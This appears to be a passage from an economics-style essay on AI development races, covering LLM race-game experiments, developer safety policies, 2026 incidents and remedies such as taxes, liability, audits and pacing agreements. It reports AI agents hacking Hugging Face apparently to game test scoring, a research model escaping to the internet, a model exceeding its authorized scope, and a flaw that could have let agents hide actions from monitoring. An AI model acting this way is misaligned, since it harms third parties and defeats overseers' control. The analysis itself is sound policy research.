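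GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but its choices depended little on the rival's previous move, which was the main influence on people's choices. Claude Sonnet 5's choices, like people's, depended mainly on the rival's previous move, but it took far fewer risks. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on its position in the race, and those of two Gemini models on the risk of a setback. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play, and people's games included all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

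In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, it chose unsafe development 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is also mechanical, because the copies of the model that took the most risks ended up in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 84% to 87% of the time in every position. Changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models that Pham and colleagues tested with a full range of such descriptions.

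It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about the state of the race after a move and 17% of questions about expected winnings. A simulation that used language models in place of AI companies could therefore produce almost any amount of racing, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

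### What a £2 prize can show about companies

Participants in the human experiment earned £2 plus up to £5 more for about 20 minutes. A setback cost the winner a few pounds and harmed nobody else. A company that causes a disaster can lose its business, and it has lawyers, directors and worried employees to warn it of that risk. But it also has far more to gain from winning, so it is hard to say whether higher stakes would make players more careful or more competitive.

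The game also mixed the motive to win with the motive to earn points in each round. Whatever the rival did, an unsafe choice earned 1.4 points more in that round than a safe one. Over nine rounds this adds up to 12.6 points, which a player might want even without caring who won. The risk from an unsafe choice fell only on the player who made it, so the game had no shared-hazard externality.

Fernández Domingos and Han cite older tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when pay depended on relative performance, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the prize. The size of the effect varied with the rules and the people. Together with the copying in the AI race game, these experiments make it plausible that competition alone can lead people to take risks, but we can't infer from them how many days of testing a company would give up to overtake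 another.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause a catastrophe (harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years. They put the chance at no more than 10% if governments and companies adopted practical countermeasures. These figures are expert judgments, not observations of developers cutting safety.

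### Exceptions for rivals in safety policies

Developers' own policies come closer to showing how companies behave. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It still promises to delay in two cases, but neither covers being level with or behind a careless rival. Anthropic therefore commits to restraint where it would lose the least rank, which is close to what the race models predict.

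Anthropic's stated reason for not keeping its old pledge is that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace. A company could believe this whether it cared only about safety or wanted to protect its revenue. Anthropic may also have found that it couldn't keep the pledge, whatever its rivals did.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Normally, OpenAI won't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development too. If it relaxes these requirements, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

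OpenAI's exception is based more on danger than on competitive position. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model prevents less harm. The exception could still have a similar effect on a race, because one careless release would lower the standard OpenAI has to meet. The third condition limits how far standards could fall. If every developer but one promised to stay safer than the least careful developer, the others' standards could fall only to just above that developer's level.

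Reports of shortened testing are more direct evidence of what companies do than written exceptions, which show what a company wants to be free to do. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its newest models for dangers, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, and these explanations could both be true. Shorter testing is evidence of less safety only if the tests also found less, which a company's rivals and customers can't easily check.

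### The July breach and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

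In early August, OpenAI disclosed a second problem. It couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. The company stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security standards. It also planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

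OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on 18 August. It had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff couldn't continue their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

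A third pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of its closed test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

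These decisions show that a developer can slow down on its own while it is still competing. OpenAI's stated reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* all concerned its own systems: the Hugging Face incident, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. OpenAI also said that the August changes were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of a need to prepare for similar developments outside the company. He presented rivals' progress as a reason for more safety work, the opposite of what a simple race model predicts.

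### How much did the pauses cost?

The pauses are weaker evidence against racing than they first appear, because they were short and covered only some of OpenAI's work. In Gan's model, a developer that is level with two rivals and makes no progress for 11 days lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 32.7%. These figures are only illustrative, but even a company that cared a great deal about rank might accept a loss that small.

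OpenAI's new monitoring uses extra compute for as long as it runs, and may set the company back more than a pause of a week or two. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed. If that figure applied to everything OpenAI runs, a rival that skipped such monitoring could do about a fifth more work on the same chips. If OpenAI kept the monitoring while rivals went without it, that would be better evidence of restraint than a short pause.

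The pauses also protected the developers themselves. A developer whose agents break into other companies can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Even a company that ignored all harm to others would have reason to stop such activity, just as the dye works would repair a leak that was ruining its own cloth. The race models concern precautions that mainly benefit others, which developers are more tempted to skimp on.

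Outside checks suggest that the repairs were needed but don't confirm that they worked. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

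### Other delays in 2026

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI did so after internal safety tests. A developer that shelves a release loses sales as well as time, while its rivals' models stay on the market. But the tests had found that Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, and many business customers would reject such a product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay as well as a safety one.

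Anthropic's case resembles OpenAI's training pauses. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments after finding that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. The incidents are the most obvious explanation for the pause, and fear of liability may have added to the pressure. Rivals weren't to blame for the flaws in Anthropic's tests, and training faster wouldn't have fixed them.

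Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He didn't want a coordinated slowdown, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof that companies act responsibly on their own. Safety may still have been the real cause, but outsiders can't easily tell, because a company delaying a model over an ordinary technical problem would also get more credit by calling the delay caution.

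An upcoming share sale is another possible motive for caution. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge suggested in the French technology site Clubic that companies sometimes act cautiously before a stock-market listing because they are unsure investors will approve. A developer has reason to hurry if investors reward rank, but it also has reason to wait if they fear a scandal shortly before a listing. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidential listing papers in the summer of 2026, so this motive could have played a part alongside the incidents. In the same article, Roger Alford, a former antitrust official at the US Justice Department, attributed the developers' interest in a joint slowdown to their reluctance to slow down alone while rivals advance at full speed.

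### Do customers punish unsafe products?

Zuckerberg argues more broadly that competition itself rewards safety. Clubic reported that he thinks developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product and a developer that sold one would fall behind. He compared AI companies to carmakers, arguing that refusing to sell a faster car until it is safe is very different from giving up on making better cars.

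If he is right, a developer that cuts safety falls in rank, and the contest that drives the 2013 model mostly disappears. His argument works best for faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files wants one that won't delete them or send them to strangers. A developer with a reputation for reliable agents could charge more for them, so its rivals would have to improve their own.

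But buyers mainly pay to protect themselves, and that protection can endanger other people, as heavy cars do in Robert Frank's example. Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's agents in July, and it could have been harmed without being a customer. A buyer choosing between two AI models has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to attack a third company, unless the buyer would also face legal liability or bad publicity.

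Customers also have to recognize a danger before they can avoid it. They will soon leave a developer whose product has a flaw that appears every day, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster will usually produce no sign before it is too late. In the meantime, a developer that ignored the risk will look as safe as one that spent months reducing it. Market pressure is therefore likely to improve everyday reliability much more than protection against rare catastrophes.

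### Isolating the effect of a rival's release

None of these experiments and cases isolates the effect of a rival's release on a developer's safety work. Doing so would require dated records of that work, such as days of testing, compute used for monitoring, and known problems left unsolved at launch. A researcher could then compare a developer's safety effort before and after a rival released a stronger model.

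That comparison could still mislead, because a technical advance may let two developers finish new models in the same month and also shorten their testing by making it quicker. Incidents also affect several companies at once, as the breaches of 2026 did. A better study would use a release that came earlier or later than expected for an unrelated reason, such as a late chip delivery. If developers with competing products cut their testing after a surprise release while others didn't, rivalry would be the most likely cause.

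OpenAI's framework has an exception that lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release. Using it could provide one clear case of a developer cutting safety because of competition. OpenAI promised to announce any use of the exception, so the public would know. But the company is now rewriting the framework, and the promise will be useful only if the new version keeps it.

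## Taxes, liability, safety subsidies and audits

If competition leads developers to cut safety, governments could try the remedies they already use for pollution. Against climate change, economists usually recommend both a price on emissions and support for research, because they see two market failures. Companies emit too much because they pay nothing for the harm their emissions do. They also invent too little clean technology, because rivals can copy an invention without paying for the research. Adam Jaffe, Richard Newell and Robert Stavins argued in 2005 that governments should use both policies. A carbon tax makes a better solar panel more valuable but doesn't stop rivals from copying it, and a research grant doesn't stop existing power stations from polluting.

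Safety research resembles clean technology. Suppose a new way of testing AI models costs $30 million to develop and would save each of three developers $20 million. Together they would save $60 million, but a developer that paid for the work alone would lose $10 million, so none of them does it. A subsidy of slightly more than $10 million would make the work profitable for a single developer. A post by the research institute LawAI makes the same distinction. It proposes liability as the centrepiece of AI governance, but as a remedy for the risks that developers impose on others, not for the shortage of safety research.

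Racing adds a third market failure, business stealing, which also drives patent races. Even if a tax charged developers for all the danger they created and a grant paid for the new tests, a developer that finished a month early would still take customers from its rivals.

### A tax on speed

A government could add the rivals' loss to the tax. In the earlier example with two developers, the charge for danger was 5 and the full charge was 32. In the three-developer example from Gan's model, the prize is $300 billion. If one developer finishes a month sooner than under the common rule, its two rivals lose about $5 billion through lower chances of winning and about $0.3 billion through extra danger. The Pigouvian tax is therefore about $5.3 billion a month, and more than nine tenths of it is for lost rank.

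A tax only on danger would still greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, removing the shared-hazard externality lowers that risk from 75% to 33%, though the common rule lowers it to 6%.

The charge for lost rank depends on the size of the prize. If the three developers were competing for $900 billion, the charge would be $15 billion a month instead of $5 billion. Regulators can't look up the size of the prize, because it depends on what each developer expects to earn by leading, and a developer has an incentive to understate that if its answer sets its tax. If a government set the tax for the smaller prize when the developers expected the larger one, each would still refuse another month of delay unless a month's delay by all three lowered the cumulative hazard by about 8%. That threshold would be 12% with no tax and 0.25% under a common rule.

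*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes taxes meant to fund regulators rather than to price the harm. Setting such a tax doesn't require an estimate of the prize, but the tax would slow the race only if regulators used the money to do so.

A regulator could also find the tax rate by trial and error, raising the tax until developers slowed to the pace it wanted. But it would need to know the right pace, and if it knew that, it could limit the pace directly.

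Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, claims that a tax on unsafe releases must be combined with a minimum quality standard. In a numerical example in the preprint, which Qi labels preliminary and incomplete, the tax closes 54% of the welfare gap between an unregulated race and the best outcome, and the standard closes the rest. But the derivation is flawed. In the supposed equilibrium without a tax, two firms release at the same early moment and split the market, and each gets a payoff of about 0.15. Either could get about 0.21 by letting the other go first and releasing a better model later to 30% of the market, so this isn't an equilibrium. In another of the preprint's results, the standard achieves the best outcome alone, which would make the tax unnecessary.

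### Liability and what a company can pay

Under liability, a court assesses the harm after it happens, so no regulator has to estimate it in advance. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Victims don't always have to explain what went wrong inside a model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. But negligence is harder to prove while norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, and a race could keep those norms low if courts judge each developer by what its rivals do.

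A company can't pay more in damages than it has. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that no AI company could cover a disaster on that scale. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $16 trillion of harm, and could remove the risk by spending $20 billion. The precaution would prevent an expected loss of $160 billion. But because the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $10 billion, so it does better financially to take the risk.

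Liability deters even less when losing the race would also ruin the company. Suppose a developer would be worth $100 billion if it won and nothing if it lost. Careful work gives it a 50% chance of winning. Careless work raises that to 70%, but adds a 10% chance of a disaster whose damages would bankrupt it. Its expected value is $50 billion if it is careful and $63 billion if it is careless, so it does better by being careless. If it would still be worth $80 billion after losing the race, the expected values would be $90 billion for careful work and about $85 billion for careless work. The threat of bankruptcy is therefore enough to deter carelessness in the second case but not in the first. Raising the damages wouldn't change the first case, because they would already bankrupt the company.

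Legislators can also set penalties too low. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, according to another LawAI post. That is at most a thousandth of the damage in a billion-dollar incident, though victims may still be able to sue. State senator Scott Wiener, quoted in the post, said SB 53 was "more focused on transparency" than his earlier bill, SB 1047.

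### Collecting the money in advance

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that developers place a deposit with an independent custodian and lose it if they deploy a powerful system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. A penalty due only after an existential disaster would be useless because nobody would be left to pay it.

In the earlier example from that model, each of the two players loses 200 in a disaster, and a player does 50 better by deploying first than by waiting. The system has a 40% chance of being unsafe, so a penalty of 125 for causing a disaster would cancel that advantage by lowering the expected payoff from deploying by 50. A larger prize would require a larger penalty. The paper's rule is to charge twice what each player loses in a disaster, here 400, which deters every deployment that would leave the two players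 worse off in total.

A deposit could be smaller than this rule implies. In the paper's equations, the developer pays only if its system proves unsafe, but under the proposal an uncertified developer is certain to lose the deposit. A certain loss of 160 deters as much as a 40% chance of losing 400.

Either sum would be too large to post for a global disaster. The paper concedes that no company or government could post twice the cost of one, and it considers deposits most useful for severe but survivable accidents. It also warns that a developer might accept losing a large deposit if it expected to lose more by coming second, so the right deposit, like the right tax, depends on the value of the prize.

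Another way to find more money is to make other developers pay. A proposal in Lawfare would have frontier developers share residual liability, the damages left over when the responsible company can't pay. This would give them a reason to watch each other's safety work. But a developer that waited would still owe its share of the damages from a rival's disaster, just as it would for its own. Shared liability, like the shared danger, would therefore not make waiting more attractive than deploying.

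Compulsory insurance could help cover losses and monitor developers. An insurer can charge careless developers more, inspect their work and refuse to cover them. But insurance can also increase risk, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that the benefit can outweigh this harm for catastrophic risks, where market pressure does little to make companies careful. Competing insurers have also sometimes undercharged to win market share. Trout therefore favours a single insurer that would cover only catastrophes and would ideally be owned by the few large developers it insures. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, though it did not fund the research.

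An insurer that covered every leading developer could require all of them to take the same precautions, so none would fall behind by doing so. This would come close to a common rule on safety work, though developers could still go as fast as the insurer's conditions allowed. The LawAI post on SB 53, however, argues that liability is of limited value against many of the most significant AI risks, and attributes this to the insurers who would ordinarily help to manage and price those risks.

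### When cheaper compute makes a race safer

Governments can also pay developers to be careful. The case for a subsidy is that it is less likely than a tax to suppress useful work. But developers can easily redirect a subsidy, for example by using cheap compute meant for safety to build a stronger model.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this choice. Developers buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so two equal developers have even odds however much they both buy. A disaster at any developer costs everyone the prize and does further damage. Performance p and safety s depend on the compute spent on each, X_p and X_s:

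p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, while α and β measure how well it scales with compute. The key number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 1, a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of safety by about 1% unless the developer does more safety work. When customers reject unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars, θ could be low or even negative.

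For identical developers, cheaper compute makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its equations and figures agree with each other.) Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a fall in price leads each developer to buy four times as much compute for both safety and performance. Each developer's performance doubles. Its chance of avoiding disaster, if it was 80% before, rises to 85% if θ is 0.5 but falls to 74% if θ is 1.5. The extra safety work is the same in both cases, but when θ is 1.5 it doesn't offset the danger added by the higher performance. Neither developer's odds of winning change, because both increased their compute by the same proportion.

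The same condition applies to a tax on compute. If θ is high, more expensive compute slows capabilities more than it harms safety. If θ is low, the tax makes the race more dangerous, because developers cut back on safety work that was advancing faster than their models' capabilities. Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improve similarly with size, but this is weak evidence about systems that are much harder to control.

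### Subsidizing one developer

A large enough subsidy for a single developer can make the race as safe as the government likes. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer with nearly free compute gets so far ahead that its rivals can't compete, and it can then put its resources into safety. A small subsidy can make the race less safe when safety is hard to maintain, because it improves performance without ending the competition. The result also requires that the developer want performance only to win. If it values more capable AI for its own sake, it will keep pursuing performance after its rivals have dropped out.

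In the model, the most careful developer is often not the best one to subsidize. Subsidizing its compute puts pressure on its rival, which may sacrifice safety to stay in the race, and the added danger from the rival can exceed the added safety from the subsidized developer. If the careful developer is the one that fears a disaster more, it is often better to subsidize the other. A lead reduces the pressure on the less careful developer to be reckless, and the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. If the developers differ instead in how difficult they think safety is, helping the one that thinks it is difficult is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety is very easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

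Jensen and colleagues reached these findings by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, and they don't claim to have proved them. The policy would also be hard to carry out, because a government would have to choose the winner of the most valuable contest in the technology industry and spend enough to complete the policy, since stopping halfway could be worse than doing nothing.

In the model, compute has the same price whether developers use it for safety or for winning, so the results don't show what would happen if a government subsidized only safety work. The payoffs suggest that some of the subsidy's benefit would be lost, because a safer race makes a developer more likely to survive to enjoy its prize and so gives it more reason to spend on winning.

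### Developers that spend safety on speed

Gan estimated the size of this effect by making safety research more productive. If each month of research yielded 25% more knowledge, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise the share of compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, up to a doubling of productivity, the faster race cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

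A government could instead require more safety work from everyone. Gan tested this by setting the share of compute that every developer must spend on safety:

| Compute for safety | Capability research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the share from 5% to 25% removes 21 points of risk. If the developers had stayed at their old speed, the risk would be about 46% under Gan's equations, so the extra speed cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Most of the gap between 53.6% and 4.1% remains because even developers that didn't speed up would still be racing, which would leave safety research far less time to work than it gets under the common rule.

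Extra compute is also a weak substitute for time in this model. Gan assumes that half of what researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute they get. Five times the compute therefore speeds up learning by only 62%, and researchers can learn as much from a few extra months. If safety research benefits more from compute than Gan assumes, the requirement would achieve more.

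The model probably exaggerates the response at 25%. Developers that put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into capability research have none left for customers. They can do this because the model leaves out the revenue from serving customers during the race. Real developers need that revenue, so they would probably move some compute from research to safety, and the requirement might then slow them down.

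### What audits can change

The accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside audits of their safety controls but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from getting ahead. The audits may reduce the danger if they lead developers to do more or better safety work, within the limits the table suggests. The model doesn't cover how well auditors would do their job. A good auditor might find flaws that extra compute would never have revealed, such as the weaknesses METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's internal systems.

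Audits would do more to offset the rank that developers gain by cutting safety if the results were public and allowed fair comparisons. Careful developers could then win business for being careful, which would take away some of that gain. But the accord doesn't require publication, and buyers would still care most about the dangers to themselves.

An audit can slow a developer directly if failing it means stopping. The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan used to calibrate the model, includes such a system, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's work and the government caps that risk. The group judged that this would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. That figure is a guess used as an input to the model, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a developer can't use its safety gains to go faster if the extra speed would take it over the cap.

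Such a check could still encourage haste, depending on its design. Qi points out that if a company must freeze its model during a fixed waiting period, and the first to submit is the first to release, companies will compete to submit early and may hand in unfinished models. This concern doesn't depend on the preprint's faulty equilibrium. Companies would have less reason to submit early if their models had to pass a test, however long that took, because an unfinished model would fail.

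Developers can also learn from audits how far ahead or behind their rivals they are. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a leader that can verify its rival is far behind can put safety first. But a developer that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The paper therefore recommends that developers combine verification with an agreement to share the prize. In the example where each player loses 200 in a disaster, promising the loser 47% of the prize would deter as many deployments as the penalty of 400. The developers would have to make that promise while each still thought it might win.

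## Agreements between developers to slow down

Developers can also slow down without a tax or a regulator, either alone or by agreement. An agreement has to set a pace for everyone, let each developer see when another exceeds it, and make exceeding it unprofitable. Most of developers' promises so far would help them detect violations, but they have not agreed on a pace.

### What one developer can do alone

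Gan calculated what happens when one of three racing developers slows down and the other two adjust. All three start with 50% of their compute in capability research and face a 75% risk of catastrophe.

| Research share of the developer that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one slows | Risk if all three do | Part of the possible reduction that one achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
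| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% (the jointly best pace) | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Even when one developer almost stops, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%. Most of the fall in risk comes from the developer that slowed, because it created a third of the hazard. Under Gan's equations, the risk would be about 61% if the rivals didn't react, and their reaction lowers it to 57%. They slow a little because each now has nearly an even chance of the prize and so has more to lose in a disaster.

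The developer that slows down finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%.

In Gan's model, the three developers would not keep a promise to hold to the jointly best pace. At that pace, another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by only 0.25%, but a developer deciding for itself would accept the delay only for a reduction of at least 8.3%, so each would speed up again. However, the model has developers choose their speed only once, so none can respond if another breaks the promise.

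### The threat of renewed racing

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a breach, and the threat of a permanent race can keep both from racing. In the earlier example with a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, a breach that immediately starts a race lowers the value of a firm's future profits by 14%, from 0.400 to 0.345 times its initial profit per unit of time.

Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat also works for a wider class of profit functions, as long as the hazard is low enough for the threat to be credible. Both firms must prefer pacing together to racing together at every level of capability they will reach. So an agreement that looks good today can fail because a lead will be worth more later, when AI can do more of the work of building its successor.

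Threatening to race permanently after a breach has a weakness, since carrying out the threat hurts both firms. Both would gain by forgiving the breach and slowing down again, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the agreement. A permanent race would also be a terrible response to a false alarm. Real developers would probably do better with smaller penalties imposed by a third party, such as the loss of a deposit.

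### How long can a breach stay secret?

Developers often have stronger models inside the company than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. A rival sees only deployed models, so a firm that breaks the agreement can race unnoticed for L. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater has a permanent lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress.

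In the same example, with g = 0.5, the value of breaking the agreement is

B(L) = 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

With no lag, B(L) is 0.345, the payoff from an immediate race. With a very long lag, it approaches 0.417, the payoff from racing against a rival that never notices. Cheating is more profitable than pacing when B(L) exceeds 0.400, the payoff from pacing, which happens when L is above about 0.61. After a lag of that length, the cheater's lead makes its profits about 36% higher than if its rival had kept level.

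The longest detection lag that pacing can survive is much shorter when racing is less dangerous. It falls to about 0.27 at a hazard of 0.75, and to about 0.09 at 0.6. If one unit of time is a year, meaning that a firm racing against a stationary rival would multiply its profits by 7.4 in a year, the firms could tolerate about seven months of secrecy at a hazard of 0.9 but only about one month at 0.6. At hazards below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag. At hazards of 1.0 or more, pacing survives any lag because even secret racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

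The model assumes that a secret AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer releases it. The July breach of Hugging Face suggests that a system can be dangerous before release. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model. A secret system can also speed up the research behind the next one. An agreement would therefore have to cover work inside the companies as well as releases.

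Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could pace themselves by withholding new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a dangerous model may protect the public from misuse. But if developers keep advancing in private, each has to guess how far the others have gone, and the gap between what they have built and what they have released grows.

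### Knowing who is ahead and knowing who has cheated

In the 2013 race model, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are never in more danger than teams that know something. The two models are about different kinds of information, so this result need not contradict the case for transparency. Teams in the 2013 model learn their rivals' capabilities, which are fixed, and in a close race this tempts them to cut safety. They choose only once, so no team can offer to be careful if the others are too.

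In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can change course in response, so a firm can promise to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too. An inspector could provide much of the same benefit by reporting whether a developer had kept to an agreed limit, without revealing its test scores or how close it was to its next AI model.

Developers' ranks would still become known. Customers can compare released models, and if the limit applies only above some level of capability, a report that a developer has reached that level reveals a good deal about its rank. Some knowledge of rank is also necessary if the developers start at different levels. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has to wait for the follower to catch up before they can pace together, so it needs to know how far behind the follower is. Inspectors could keep most other details confidential.

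### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

The letter that AI company employees published in July 2026 had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. According to Fudenberg and Koh, its signatories wanted the US government to support international work on ways to pace frontier AI. They were asking for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown itself, and those means have to come first if nobody can yet verify a slowdown.

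In September, Amodei proposed three steps to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability, without halting training or technical progress. He considered this urgent because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

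Amodei's first step is for each frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh use METR as an example of how such evaluators could shorten or remove the lag. But if evaluators report a breach only to the company that committed it, its rivals are no better informed than before.

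The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support because of competition law. Holland & Knight describe two forms such limits could take. One is a checkpoint at which a model that shows a certain capability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, must pass agreed safety tests before its developer can continue. The other is a direct limit on training compute, training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

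If every developer slows down equally, their order stays the same, which favors the leader. If they instead agree to pause at a checkpoint, the leader stops first and the others can continue until they reach the same point, so the lead shrinks. A company a few months behind therefore has more reason to sign an agreement with checkpoints.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The objection is strongest against a speed limit that applies equally to all developers. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This would appeal to a leader, but a company hoping to overtake Anthropic would see it as a disadvantage.

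The third step is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media attacked the plan.

### The White House accord

According to Gan, the White House accord of 29 September asks each of its six signatories to set up four layers of oversight:

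- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. It says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" later, but such a law would still leave each company free to choose its pace.

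The accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development, but it could still help a later agreement that does, because auditors who already know a company's systems could check compliance more easily than newcomers could.

### What has happened since

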